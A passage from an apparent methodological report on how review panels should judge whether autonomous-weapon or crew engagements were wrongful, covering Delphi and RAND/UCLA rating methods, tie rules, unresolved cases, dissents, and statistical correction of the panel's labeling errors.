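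Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. Groups using questionnaires were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups working however they liked were more accurate on two. All the groups then met to discuss a few of the forecasts. Discussion made the two questionnaire groups less accurate on seven of nine forecasts, but made the other two groups more accurate on six of nine. Perhaps the questionnaire groups had already used most of what their members knew, so a meeting could only add noise.

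Dalkey concludes that discussion has no advantage over combining individual answers, and that it probably makes estimates worse more often than not. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. They were small, and Dalkey had helped invent the questionnaire method he was testing. His questions also had numerical answers, while a panel has to judge whether a shot was reasonable. Most importantly, his students worked from general knowledge and had no file to check. When one reviewer on a panel has seen a headlight shine between the tripod's legs, the others can look at the frame, so discussion can help a panel more than it could help the students.

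### The Delphi method

The questionnaire procedure in these experiments is the Delphi method. RAND dates its development to the late 1940s and early 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

The method would work as follows for a disputed engagement:

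1. The coordinator sends every reviewer the same file and question. Each reviewer answers alone, with a rating and reasons.
2. The coordinator returns a summary to everyone, usually the median, the range of the middle half of the ratings, and the reasons. No names appear on it.
3. Each reviewer reads the summary, looks at the file again and submits a new rating, which may be the same as before. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) describes in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, anyone outside the middle range is invited to defend or reconsider their answer.
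4. The coordinator repeats the process until a stopping rule ends it, then calculates the group's answer from the final ratings.

The summary is anonymous so that reviewers can't see which comments came from a colonel. The coordinator must also edit comments that reveal their source, such as "When I commanded a checkpoint", and remove guesses about whether software or a crew fired. All rounds must finish before reviewers learn the shot's outcome.

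The stopping rule matters more for a panel than for a forecasting exercise. Helmer-Hirschberg describes four questionnaires, while other organizers continue until the answers converge or stop changing much. Suppose a panel votes 3–2 to clear a shot after two rounds and 3–2 to condemn it after three. An organizer who decides when to stop could then choose the label, so the charter should fix the number of rounds before the first case.

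In a typical exercise, the answers move closer together with each round, as Dalkey found in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968). This agreement is only weak evidence that the answer to a given question is accurate. In his experiments with students, groups whose answers were closer together tended to be more accurate, but for individual questions the correlation was only 0.26. The group's median was also further from the truth than random variation alone would explain, so the students shared a bias that averaging couldn't remove.

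*Delphi Critique* makes the harsher charge that the method produces "manipulated group suggestion" instead of real consensus. This is too sweeping, since Dalkey's groups usually became somewhat more accurate between rounds, though it identifies a real danger for a panel. A student who guessed ten times too many telephones had good reason to move toward the median, because the median is usually closer to the truth than most individual guesses. But a reviewer who is alone in condemning a shot may have seen something the others missed, and the median gives that reviewer no reason to reconsider except that the others disagree.

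### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

In the mid-1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted Delphi to judge when a medical procedure is worth doing. The main difference from the original method is that the experts meet between rounds.

The organizers first review the research and write a list of patient types, sometimes more than a thousand, that differ in symptoms, history and test results. According to Fitch and colleagues, a panel should have seven to 15 members, and the earliest panels had nine. Each member works alone and rates the procedure from 1 to 9 for every patient type. A 1 means the expected harm greatly outweighs the benefit, a 9 means the reverse, and a 5 means the two are about equal or the member can't judge.

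The experts then meet for a day or two. Each receives a sheet with their own ratings and the distribution of everyone else's, without names. A moderator leads them through the patients they disagree about and tries to find out why they disagree. Sometimes they have been imagining different patients, and they can then tighten a definition or split one type into two. Fitch and colleagues advise the moderator to ask an open question, such as "What do you think of this kind of patient?", rather than ask an outlier to justify a rating in front of the group. Everyone then rates the list again privately. The moderator does not push for consensus, because the aim is to learn whether a disagreement is real or comes from fatigue or a misunderstanding.

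For each type of patient, the median of the final ratings determines whether the procedure is appropriate (7 to 9), uncertain (4 to 6) or inappropriate (1 to 3). If the experts disagree, the procedure is uncertain whatever the median.

In the usual definition for a nine-member panel, the experts disagree if at least three of them rate from 1 to 3 and at least three rate from 7 to 9. This rule is awkward for other panel sizes, so researchers in Madrid developed a formula that works for any number of ratings. It starts with the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. The experts disagree if that distance is greater than

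2.35 + 1.5 × *A*,

where *A* is how far the midpoint between the two percentiles lies from 5, the middle of the scale. The threshold is lowest when the ratings are balanced around the middle, where a given spread is most likely to mean that the experts are on opposite sides.

A weapons panel could use the same scale, with 1 for clearly not wrongful and 9 for clearly wrongful. A 5 should mean that the reviewer has seen all the evidence and finds the arguments evenly balanced. A reviewer who can't judge, for example because the last four seconds of video are missing, should label the engagement unresolved instead.

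### How accurate and repeatable these panels are

The best evidence of panel accuracy comes from a 1984 panel that rated surgery on the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. Only one randomized trial of the operation existed then, and six more followed over the next 14 years. Fitch and colleagues report that the new trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 types of patient, who accounted for about 30% of operations, and contradicted none. The trials did not test the ratings for the other 70%. A weapons panel could never check its judgments this way, because no later experiment can show whether a shot was reasonable.

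Repeatability is easier to test. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) had three nine-member panels rate operations to restore blood flow to the heart, and three rate hysterectomy. They assigned experts to the panels at random and gave every panel for a procedure the same list of patients. Fitch and colleagues, whose manual shares two contributors with the study, report that agreement was good among the heart panels but less than adequate among the hysterectomy panels. They suspect this is because the available research was much stronger for the heart operations.

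*Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases to Improve the Methods*, a plan for a study of two online panels, notes that the repeatability of expert panels is rarely better than moderate, whether the experts meet in person or online. The study's organizers would accept 70% agreement between their two panels. Two weapons panels could disagree on 300 of 1,000 files and still meet that standard.

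Reviewers judging a shot at a checkpoint have a written standard but no experimental trials to settle their disputes, so their task is probably more like judging a hysterectomy than a heart operation. Park, Fink and colleagues (1986), in *Physician ratings of appropriate indications for six medical and surgical procedures*, found that physicians generally agreed more after meeting than before. But agreement within one panel after discussion doesn't mean that a different panel would have reached the same conclusion.

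### Four ratings of the tripod case

Suppose the panel has four voters when it reviews the shot taken at dusk. One of the operators cannot vote because he had to check the scenario while the substitute was ill, so he knows that the tube was a tripod.

The other operator rates the shot 2, because the soldiers had been warned of a rocket attack and the man swung the tube toward them. The serving lawyer rates it 4. The university lawyer rates it 7, because there seems to have been time for a loudspeaker warning. The analyst rates it 8, because people unload vans at dusk every day. The coordinator circulates the ratings and reasons without names, and everyone rates the shot again.

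| | Operator | Serving lawyer | University lawyer | Analyst | Median | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Second rating | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |

The gap between the reviewers' ratings has narrowed by a third, but the panel is no closer to agreeing on a label. Two reviewers still lean toward clearing the shot, two still lean toward condemning it, and the median has not changed.

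The Madrid formula also indicates disagreement in both rounds, but only narrowly. The percentile range is 3.3 points in the first round and 3.1 in the second, and the threshold is about 3.03 in both. If the operator had moved one more point, to 4, the range would have been 3.0 and the threshold 3.1. The formula would then have indicated no disagreement, even though the reviewers were still split two against two. Its designers calibrated it on panels of 9, 12 and 15, and the method requires at least seven reviewers, while this panel has four. A small panel labeling weapons tests should therefore report how many reviewers are on each side and not rely on a measure of spread.

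The coordinator also can't tell from the numbers why two reviewers moved. The operator might explain in the new comment that they hadn't realized the loudspeaker needed only one second. If the analyst gives the same reasons as before, they may have drifted toward the group. Reviewers should have to name the fact or argument that changed their rating, and the coordinator should keep both sets of ratings. Another round might close the gap further, but the charter allows only two, so the case goes to the procedure for split votes.

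### Which method to use for which job

Independent votes are enough for routine cases. The panel in the running example has about 1,000 files to review, including both flagged engagements and random samples. The table compares four ways to review them, assuming that a file takes half an hour to read and each reviewer errs 10% of the time. The hours also assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, so two reviewers would disagree on 18% of files.

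| Method | Reviewer hours | Wrong labels if mistakes are independent | Wrong labels if their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 500 | 10% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | 1,090 | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| Two reviewers, and the other three if they disagree | 1,270 | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| All five reviewers | 2,500 | 0.9% | 8.4% |

Sending each file to two reviewers, with the other three in reserve, gives the best balance of cost and accuracy. It costs about half as much as sending every file to all five and is only slightly less accurate. If the reviewers' mistakes are strongly correlated, however, extra votes help little, so the choice of pairs matters more than the number of votes. The operators and the serving lawyer probably have the most training in common, so each pair should combine one of them with the university lawyer or the analyst, but should never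 consist of two lawyers.

Two reviewers who make the same mistake will agree, and nobody else will see the file. The coordinator should send a random 5% of the agreed files to the other three reviewers, without telling them that the pair has already voted. With 820 agreed files, this would take about 60 hours. The check would catch mistakes that the pair shares but not ones that the whole panel shares.

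If the first two reviewers disagree, the case counts as hard, and all five reviewers should vote alone and then complete a single anonymous Delphi round. The coordinator's summary should include every reason and the exact place in the file that supports it, but leave out the ratings and the number of votes on each side. This departs from the standard method, and no one appears to have tested it on weapons engagements. But it would let one reviewer point the others to a detail, such as a headlight visible in one frame, without telling anyone that they are outnumbered. The reviewers also don't need to meet, which removes the advantage a colonel would have in a face-to-face discussion.

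If each reviewer takes ten minutes to reread a file and vote again, the 180 hard cases would add 150 hours. With the 60 hours of checks, the panel's total is about 1,480 hours, or roughly 300 per reviewer. If the first pair disagreed on a third of the files instead of 18%, the total would be about 1,830 hours.

The panel could do this work over a computer network, which would need to be secure if the files were classified. *Conducting Online Expert panels* found that online expert panels were feasible. Two of its contributors had developed the software they were testing, and they acknowledged that it needed further trials.

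Drafting the charter is the only job that calls for a meeting, because the drafters are writing rules and need to argue about what words mean, not decide whether a particular crew or system did wrong. The RAND/UCLA method suits this well. A panel of nine lawyers, commanders and civilian-harm analysts could each rate 60 versions of the checkpoint scene that vary the view of the tube, the warnings and the distance to bystanders. They would then meet to discuss the versions they disagreed on and rate all 60 again. If some had assumed that the loudspeaker worked and others that it was broken, they could fix the description. If they still disagreed about how long a soldier must wait after a warning, the charter would need a rule on that.

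The list of scenes should stay close to what the test will contain. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, physicians rated 2,894 imagined patients, but researchers needed only 259 of them to classify 1,020 real operations. Eight hours of reading, five hours of rating and a two-day meeting would take each drafter about 29 hours, and the whole group about 260. A second group could rate the same scenes in another 260 hours, without seeing the first group's answers. If the two groups set different thresholds, as the hysterectomy panels might have, the organizers would learn this before the choice of drafters affected any labels.

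## Ties, unresolved cases and written dissent

After two rounds of ratings, the panel is still split two to two over the shot at dusk. The operator and the serving lawyer would clear it, and the university lawyer and the analyst would condemn it. The second operator can't vote because they checked the scenario. The charter needs a rule for such ties.

A full panel of five can deadlock too, for example if two reviewers vote "wrongful", two "not wrongful" and one "unresolved". The white paper *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* describes a similar split among three physicians, one of whom thinks there is too little information, and suggests that they discuss the case. The tripod reviewers have already exchanged their reasons, so another discussion may add little except pressure to give in.

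### Six ways to end a tie

| Rule | Label for the tripod shot | Error it favors | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chair decides | Depends on the chair | Whichever error the chair tends to make | Appoint a chair whose views are known |
| An extra reviewer votes | Depends on the reviewer | Whichever error that reviewer tends to make | Pick the reviewer after the tie |
| A second panel hears the case afresh | Unknown, and possibly another tie | Neither, if chance decides who sits on it | Ask for new panels until one gives the desired label |
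| Doubt counts as wrongful | Wrongful | False wrongful labels | Get two hostile reviewers onto a panel of four |
| Doubt counts as not wrongful | Not wrongful | Missed wrongful engagements | Get two lenient reviewers onto the panel, or lose the footage |
| The case stays unresolved | Unresolved | Neither, if the final report counts it openly | Avoid hard decisions, then leave them out of the failure rate |

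Military boards often let one person break a tie. Under the U.S. Army's *AR 15–6* (2016), a board of officers decides by majority, and the president's vote settles a tie. *AR 15–6* (2006) made the senior voting member president, so rank determined who broke a tie. The Army changed the regulation again in June 2025, as Bracknell discusses in *The Army’s ‘New’ Investigative Standards Are Not New at All*, and the voting rule may have changed with it. The president of another Pentagon board votes only when the other members tie, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 47*.

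Letting the chair break ties is quick, which suits a commander who needs an answer. In a test campaign, however, the same chair would settle every tie. The panel would clear the tripod shot with the serving lawyer as chair, but condemn it with the university lawyer as chair. Whoever appointed the chair would therefore strongly influence the failure rate.

An extra reviewer spreads that power more widely. The obvious choice for the tripod case is the substitute operator, because the missing vote is an operator's. Operators may be more lenient than lawyers about this kind of shot, but the organizers accepted that balance when they chose the panel. The Army's 2006 edition let the appointing authority list alternates in a fixed order, and a panel should copy this rule. The newcomer should receive only the case file, without the other reviewers' votes, although the Army required late arrivals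 to study the earlier proceedings.

A second panel would need at least two and a half hours of reading per case and might also tie. Allowing one also encourages repeated appeals. If each new panel were equally likely to clear or condemn the shot, a manufacturer who could ask for three panels would have an 88% chance of getting at least one that cleared it. A charter that allows a rehearing should allow only one and make its result final.

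The legal presumption that a person is a civilian governs whom soldiers may attack, and reviewers have already applied it when they answer the distinction question. Using it again to justify labeling a case wrongful because they disagree would count the same doubt twice.

The case for counting doubt as not wrongful is stronger, because the panel's standard is "more likely than not" and a panel split two against two has not met it. Motions in ordinary meetings also fail on a tie. AASB's *Tie Vote Fails*, guidance for Alaskan school boards, describes a five-member board whose motion fails on a two-to-two vote after one member withdraws over a conflict of interest.

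Under that rule, though, the label depends on how the coordinator words the motion. If the panel ties, the shot is cleared when the motion was to find it wrongful, but labeled wrongful when the motion was to find it acceptable. Lawmakers have dealt with this by specifying the result of a tie for each type of question. In an earlier version of the court-martial voting law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 852*, a tied vote on whether to remove a member removed that member. Arkansas's military code, in PocketLaw's *Convictions, sentences, etc*, has the same rule, but a tied vote on a motion for a not-guilty finding goes against the accused.

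A court must reach a result because the accused has to be convicted or released, but testers can publish an uncertain number. The best rule is therefore to have the next substitute on the list vote alone, and to leave the case unresolved if no label then has a majority. For example, if the substitute operator is still ill when the panel closes its files, the tripod case stays unresolved.

### What unresolved cases do to the failure rate

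Suppose the panel labels 12 of the system's 320 flagged engagements wrongful, 20 unresolved and 288 not wrongful. (Earlier examples assumed 36 wrongful labels.) The rate of wrongful engagements among all 8,000 depends on how the organizers treat the 20 unresolved cases.

| Treatment of the 20 unresolved cases | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as not wrongful | 12 ÷ 8,000 | 0.15% |
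| Drop them from the count | 12 ÷ 7,980 | 0.15% |
| Assume the same share is wrongful as among the resolved files (4%) | 12.8 ÷ 8,000 | 0.16% |
| Use the reviewers' average probability, here 45% | 21 ÷ 8,000 | 0.26% |
| Count them all as wrongful | 32 ÷ 8,000 | 0.40% |

Dropping the unresolved cases gives almost the same rate as clearing them all, so it is not neutral. Assuming they resemble the resolved cases is not much better, since a case that divides the panel is probably more troubling than one that two reviewers cleared at once. The reviewers' probabilities give a more sensible middle figure, provided their confidence is accurate.

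The organizers should publish both ends of the range, 0.15% and 0.40%, and mark any figure in between as an estimate. Suppose the buyer will accept a rate of at most 0.25%, or 20 wrongful engagements. The system meets that limit only if at most eight of the unresolved cases were wrongful. The test has not shown whether it does, and publishing only the 0.15% rate would hide that.

The range matters even more when the system is compared with human crews. Suppose the panel labels six of the crews' 2,000 engagements wrongful and two unresolved, a range of 0.30% to 0.40%. The system's failure rate is half the crews' if the organizers count every unresolved case as acceptable, but the two rates are equal if they count every one as wrongful. If the system's unresolved cases were all wrongful and the crews' were all acceptable, the system's rate would be 0.40% and the crews' 0.30%.

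A single figure would reward bad behavior, though a commander may find a range unhelpful in deciding whether to field a weapon. If only the lower end of the range counted, a manufacturer would gain from every lost recording. If only the upper end counted, a reviewer who wanted the weapon to fail could vote "unresolved" whenever they could not get a case labeled wrongful. The upper end is a limit, not a forecast, so reporting it does not imply that anyone believes all 20 cases were wrongful.

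The final report should also give the reason for each unresolved label. In this example, 11 of the 20 are split votes and nine lack evidence. Better recorders might have settled the cases that lack evidence, but the split votes may need a clearer charter. Engagements with faulty scenarios are not among the 20 because the organizers have already excluded them. The range does not cover wrongful engagements that the screen missed or resolved cases that the panel mislabeled.

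### Majority or supermajority

The example panel condemns or clears a shot by simple majority, three votes out of five. A court-martial can convict only if three-fourths of the members present agree, according to the U.S. Code's *Votes required for conviction, sentencing, and other matters*. The older version reproduced in ucmj.us' *Article 52. Number of votes required* set the threshold at two-thirds for most offenses. A death sentence needs a unanimous vote, while a majority decides most other matters.

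On a panel of five, a three-fourths threshold requires four votes. Suppose each reviewer errs 10% of the time, in either direction, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring four votes instead of three to label a shot wrongful would cut the share of acceptable shots mislabeled as wrongful from 0.9% to 0.05%. It would also raise the share of wrongful shots that the panel misses from 0.9% to 8.1%.

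Like proof beyond reasonable doubt, that trade-off protects the accused, so it does not suit a panel that is only measuring a failure rate. Congress also tilted the reconsideration procedure towards the accused. In a court of eight, conviction takes six votes, but three members can reopen a finding of guilty because only five are then left to oppose reopening it. A weapons panel with that rule would reconsider "wrongful" labels far more readily than clearances, which would lower the measured failure rate.

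A fairer version would require four votes for either label and leave every three-to-two split unresolved. With the same error rates, about 8% of files would split that way. If all five reviewers judged the 320 flagged files, about 26 would be unresolved, which alone would widen the range by more than 0.3 percentage points. Simple majority is the better default, as long as the organizers publish how many labels were decided by a single vote.

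### What a dissent should contain

Military boards differ on whether dissenting members must explain their votes. An Army board member who disagrees may sign a minority report in place of the main one. Members of the board that corrects Navy personnel records must submit a minority report with reasons whenever they disagree, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The Air Force's discharge board makes minority opinions optional, but any opinion must cite findings, conclusions and reasons, according to the text on FindLaw. The Navy's discharge board does not require a statement of minority views, according to its rules on CustomsMobile.

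When written dissent is optional, the record is hard to interpret. Perry writes in *Minority reports* that he has seen few split decisions on the Army boards that assess soldiers' fitness to serve. The members may really agree, or the losing side may see little point in writing a report. A panel should therefore require a short explanation from every reviewer in a split case, including those in the majority.

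The explanation can be short. *AR20250010564*, a 2025 decision by a three-member Army board, concerns an officer who lost his command after an incident related to COVID-19 and wanted credit for the full tour. The majority reasoned that he would presumably have finished the tour if the Army had not removed him. The minority replied that the removal was justified and that he had not finished the tour. A few sentences are enough to show that the members disagreed about what should count rather than about what happened.

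Members of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, can attach separate statements to its reports. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, the board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, accepted its main conclusions but wrote separately that the pilots' fatigue had contributed to the crash. This is a good model for a panel because readers can see which finding is disputed and rely on the rest.

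Judges at the International Court of Justice may also publish separate opinions. In 1996, they split seven to seven on whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. The president used his casting vote to break the tie, and the court answered that it could not reach a definite conclusion. All 14 judges explained their votes in writing. The seven who voted against that answer had different reasons, which the vote count does not show. Some thought the weapons were always unlawful, while another thought the court should not have taken the question.

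Each reviewer on a weapons panel should record their vote, the ballot question on which they disagreed with their colleagues, their reason, and what evidence would change their mind. The last item is useful, though none of the military rules above appears to require it. If a reviewer would change their vote on learning that a loudspeaker was broken, the sensor engineer can check whether it was. If no evidence would change their vote, the disagreement is probably about the standard.

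### The record for the tripod case

The record would begin by listing the label as "unresolved" and the cause as a tied vote. It would also include the facts that one operator had seen the simulator's record, the substitute was ill and the file had no gaps. The four positions would follow.

| | Operator | Serving lawyer | University lawyer | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Not wrongful | Not wrongful | Wrongful | Wrongful |
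| Probability that the shot was wrongful | 30% | 40% | 65% | 70% |
| Could a trained operator have believed the target was lawful? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would any reasonable operator have made another check? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reason | A warning would have given an attacker time to fire | There was time for a warning, but the rocket alert made it reasonable to skip it | The loudspeaker needed one second, and there were four | A dark bar is weak evidence where people unload vans every evening |
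| What would change the vote | Proof that the tube never pointed at the soldiers | An order to give a warning even after an alert | Proof that the loudspeaker was broken | Proof that civilians rarely unload vans there |

The reviewers disagreed mainly about precautions. The two lawyers agree that there was time for a warning but differ on whether the alert excused the lack of one, so more footage would not resolve their disagreement.

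The four probabilities average 51%, but the charter should forbid using that average to label the shot wrongful. If the analyst had written 64% instead of 70%, the average would have fallen below 50% and the label would have flipped without any real change in anyone's opinion.

### Named or anonymous, public or secret

Judges at the International Court of Justice and members of the transportation safety board sign their dissents, and the Navy records board lists each member's name and vote. People tend to write more carefully under their own names, and a reader can notice if one reviewer always sides with the manufacturer.

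But a serving lawyer's next promotion may depend on officers who want the weapon, and operators may face similar pressure if their units are waiting for it. Fear of the consequences could change their votes as well as their explanations. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes no dissents, partly to protect its judges from pressure at home. Withholding all dissents goes too far for a test, because a single label that looks unanimous would hide how uncertain the failure rate is.

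A compromise is to publish the reasons under codes and keep the names on a sealed copy that an outside auditor can read. *AR20250010564* identifies its members only as numbers one to three. The tripod record would also have to omit its headings, because "analyst" identifies one person on this panel. The coordinator should assign new codes for each case, since a constant code would let a determined reader work out who wrote what. A separate table could still show how often each unnamed reviewer voted with the minority.

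Secrecy about the reasoning is harder to justify. Under the Army's 2016 regulation, nobody may release any part of a report outside normal channels without the approval of the appointing authority or another authorized official, unless a law or regulation allows it. A test sponsor with that power could publish the failure rate and withhold the dissents. The charter should instead commit the organizers in advance to publishing the vote count for every split case, the ballot question in dispute and an unclassified summary of each side's reasons. A security officer from outside the program could remove a sensor's range or the wording of an order, but should mark each deletion and never change a vote.

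Reviewers' working comments can stay private. The Air Force's discharge board sensibly keeps its discussions privileged but sends any minority opinion forward with the majority's recommendation. Reviewers can try out an argument and drop it if they know that only their final reasons will circulate.

### When dissent points to a flaw in the charter

Suppose seven of the 11 split votes concern the issue that divided the two lawyers, whether a rocket alert excuses a shot without a warning. If the same reviewer dissents every time, that person may be stricter than the others or may have misunderstood the ballot, and more training might help. If the dissenters change from case to case, the charter is probably unclear. The coordinator should classify each disagreement as about facts or about the standard, so that such patterns are visible. The charter template from Applied Clinical Trials similarly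 sorts disagreements into types, such as major and minor, and gives each its own procedure.

The legal adviser should first check whether the charter already answers the question. If it doesn't, the charter's drafters should choose a rule, such as "An alert does not remove the need for a warning if there is time to give one." They should choose it without knowing how many of the system's or the crews' labels each version would change.

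The panel must then judge the old cases again. Suppose it finds six wrongful shots in the system's first 4,000 engagements, adopts the rule, and finds 12 in the next 4,000. The rate is 0.15% under the old charter and 0.30% under the new one, so the combined rate of about 0.23% doesn't measure performance under either. The system might have behaved identically throughout, with the rate doubling only because the charter changed.

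The organizers should rerun the screen on all 10,000 engagements, rather than reopen only the split cases, and send the panel every shot without a warning, whether the system or a crew fired it. Two reviewers may have quickly cleared a shot because both thought an alert excused it, and that label could change too. To keep this second review blind, the coordinator should either hold back the outcomes until the charter is final or recruit new reviewers.

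A charter is supposed to prevent changes to the standard after cases have been seen, and a manufacturer with a poor score can always find an ambiguous phrase. The charter should therefore state how many split votes on one question trigger a review, and the organizers should publish the failure rate under both the old and revised wording. If the unclear rule affects only two or three files, the organizers would do better to finish the campaign under the old charter, leave those files unresolved and fix the wording before the next test.

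## Measuring the panel's errors and their effect on the failure rate

Even a panel with a clear charter will mislabel some engagements. The effect on the failure rate depends on the true share of wrongful engagements, *p*, and on the panel's two error rates. φ is the rate at which the panel labels engagements wrongful when they were not, and θ is the rate at which it misses wrongful ones.

The wrongful engagements that the panel catches contribute *p*(1 − θ) to the reported rate. Acceptable engagements make up 1 − *p* of the total, and the panel condemns a share φ of them. The reported failure rate is therefore

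*p*(1 − θ) + (1 − *p*)φ.

Suppose the panel reviews all 8,000 of the system's engagements, and eight (0.1%) were truly wrongful. With θ at 10% and φ at 1%, the panel finds about seven of the eight and falsely labels about 80 others as wrongful. It reports a failure rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives a standard formula for the share of positive labels that are correct, which here is only 8%. Engineers who investigated every engagement labeled wrongful would spend most of their time looking for faults that don't exist.

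A panel with these error rates would report too high a failure rate when *p* is below φ ÷ (φ + θ) and too low a rate when *p* is above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive this threshold, in different notation, for AI judges (language models that grade other models' answers) in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For this panel the threshold is about 9%, far above any failure rate that a buyer would accept.

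A screen removes most of the excess. If it flags 320 engagements, including all eight wrongful ones, the panel reviews only 312 acceptable files. It then makes about three false labels instead of 80 and reports a failure rate of 0.13%. But flagged files are probably harder to judge than the rest. If φ were 5% among them, the panel would make about 16 false labels and report a rate of almost 0.3%.

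Panel errors in the random sample of unflagged files can also inflate the estimated failure rate. If the panel reads 300 of these files with φ at 1%, it will label about three proper engagements wrongful. Each sampled file represents about 26 engagements, so those three errors would add about 77 false failures to the estimate. The organizers should have every wrongful label in the sample checked before projecting it onto the other files.

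### Subtracting the expected errors

If the organizers know φ and θ, they can work backward from the reported rate, *r*, to the true one. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by rearranging the formula for the reported rate. In the panel's notation, *r* equals φ + *p*(1 − φ − θ), so

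*p* = (*r* − φ) ÷ (1 − φ − θ).

In the example, (1.09% − 1%) ÷ 0.89 gives 0.1%, which is correct. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small mistake in φ has a large effect. The organizers would get 0.21% if they believed φ was 0.9%, and a negative failure rate if they believed it was 1.1%. Even if they know φ exactly, chance can change the result. A panel that makes 80 false labels on average could easily make 70 or 90, and the corrected rate would then be slightly below zero or 0.24%.

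Edwards and colleagues' example has the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 known infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected women. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to almost 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the separate study.

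Researchers argued publicly over this problem in 2020, when a survey tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus. Fifty of them, or 1.5%, tested positive. The test had given false positives for two of 401 known negative samples, or 0.5%. After adjusting for the mix of people tested, the survey team estimated that 2.75% of the county had been infected, with an interval of 2.01% to 3.49%. Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, allowed for more uncertainty about the false-positive rate and got an interval of 0.09% to 3.51%.

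The researchers later revised their interval to between 0.7% and 1.8%, while the statisticians Gelman and Carpenter put it at 0.3% to 2.1%. The analysis in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) supports such figures only if the true false-positive rate was close to 0.5%. That was uncertain, because a rate of 1.5% could account for all 50 positives and would still produce two or fewer errors in 401 samples about 6% of the time.

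The weapons panel in the example is in a worse position because its reported rate is barely above φ, while the share of positive tests in Santa Clara was three times the measured false-positive rate.

The organizers can measure φ with planted cases, which are files with answers settled in advance that the coordinator mixes in with the real ones. Suppose the panel reads 300 planted lawful cases and makes no false labels. By the rule of three, φ could still be as high as 1%, ten times the failure rate they want to measure. Bounding φ at 0.1% takes about 3,000 planted cases, or at least 3,000 reviewer hours, twice what the example panel needs for all its real work. Even then, the panel could have made eight false labels in 8,000 engagements, as many as there were wrongful shots.

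The organizers should also report an interval around the corrected rate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly and that several alternatives treat the error rates as known. Lee and colleagues use a formula that allows for uncertainty in both the main count and the error rates. Suppose the panel labels 87 of 8,000 engagements wrongful. In tests with planted files, it labels three of 300 lawful files wrongful and misses three of 30 wrongful ones. The formula then gives an interval of 0% to 1.2%.

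The same planted cases are much more useful if the panel reads only flagged files. Wrongful engagements then make up 2.5% of the files it reads, instead of 0.1%, so they are easier to distinguish from false labels. If the panel labels ten of the 320 flagged files wrongful, the interval for the rate of wrongful engagements is 0% to about 0.22% of all 8,000 engagements. This holds only if the planted files are as hard to judge as the flagged ones, and it leaves out any wrongful engagements the screen missed.

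### A second panel for every wrongful label

Another remedy is to send every file that the panel labels wrongful to a second, independent panel, and to count the engagement as wrongful only if both panels label it so. In the example where the first panel reads all 8,000 engagements, the second would read 87 files, which would take five people about 220 hours. If the second panel has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first panel's, it repeats only 1% of the 80 false labels, so about one remains. It also wrongly clears a tenth of the wrongful engagements that the first panel found, which lowers the number found from 7.2 to 6.5 of the eight. The reported rate is then 0.09%, close to the true rate of 0.1%.

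This arithmetic comes from Kahan and colleagues, who advise against two-stage review in most clinical trials. Adding a second panel lowers the false-label rate from φ (1%) to φ² (0.01%) but raises the share of wrongful engagements missed from 10% to 19%. The second panel improves the estimate only when wrongful engagements are rare. If 30% of engagements were wrongful, one panel would report 27.7% and two would report 24.3%.

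In this example, about 80 of the 87 wrongful labels are mistakes, compared with about one of the 7,900 clearances. Rereading every clearance would take thousands of hours and produce new false labels. A critic could still object that rereading only the wrongful labels favors the manufacturer. The organizers should write the rule into the charter and apply it to the crews as well, so that the soldiers get the same second review as the system.

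The second panel must not know which shots the first panel condemned. The coordinator could mix the 87 files with 87 that the first panel cleared, which would double the number of files the second panel has to read. In a cancer trial described by Sjoquist and colleagues, a radiologist initially disagreed with the local doctors in six cases that were later settled. A second radiologist, who did not know the first one's conclusions, agreed with the local doctors in four of them. Six cases are too few to establish a rate, and the second radiologist could have been wrong, but the result is a reason not to rely on a single objection.

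The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks as the two panels' mistakes become more correlated.

| Correlation between the panels' mistakes | False wrongful labels left | Wrongful engagements found, of 8 | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 6.6 | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 6.8 | 0.59% |
| 1 | 80 | 7.2 | 1.09% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two panels' errors leaves more false labels than true ones. To reduce the correlation, the organizers could choose reviewers with different training and have a different clerk prepare the second set of files from the original recordings, in case the first clerk made an error. But both panels would still read the same charter, and an ambiguous phrase in it could mislead them in the same way.

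### Why high agreement can mislead

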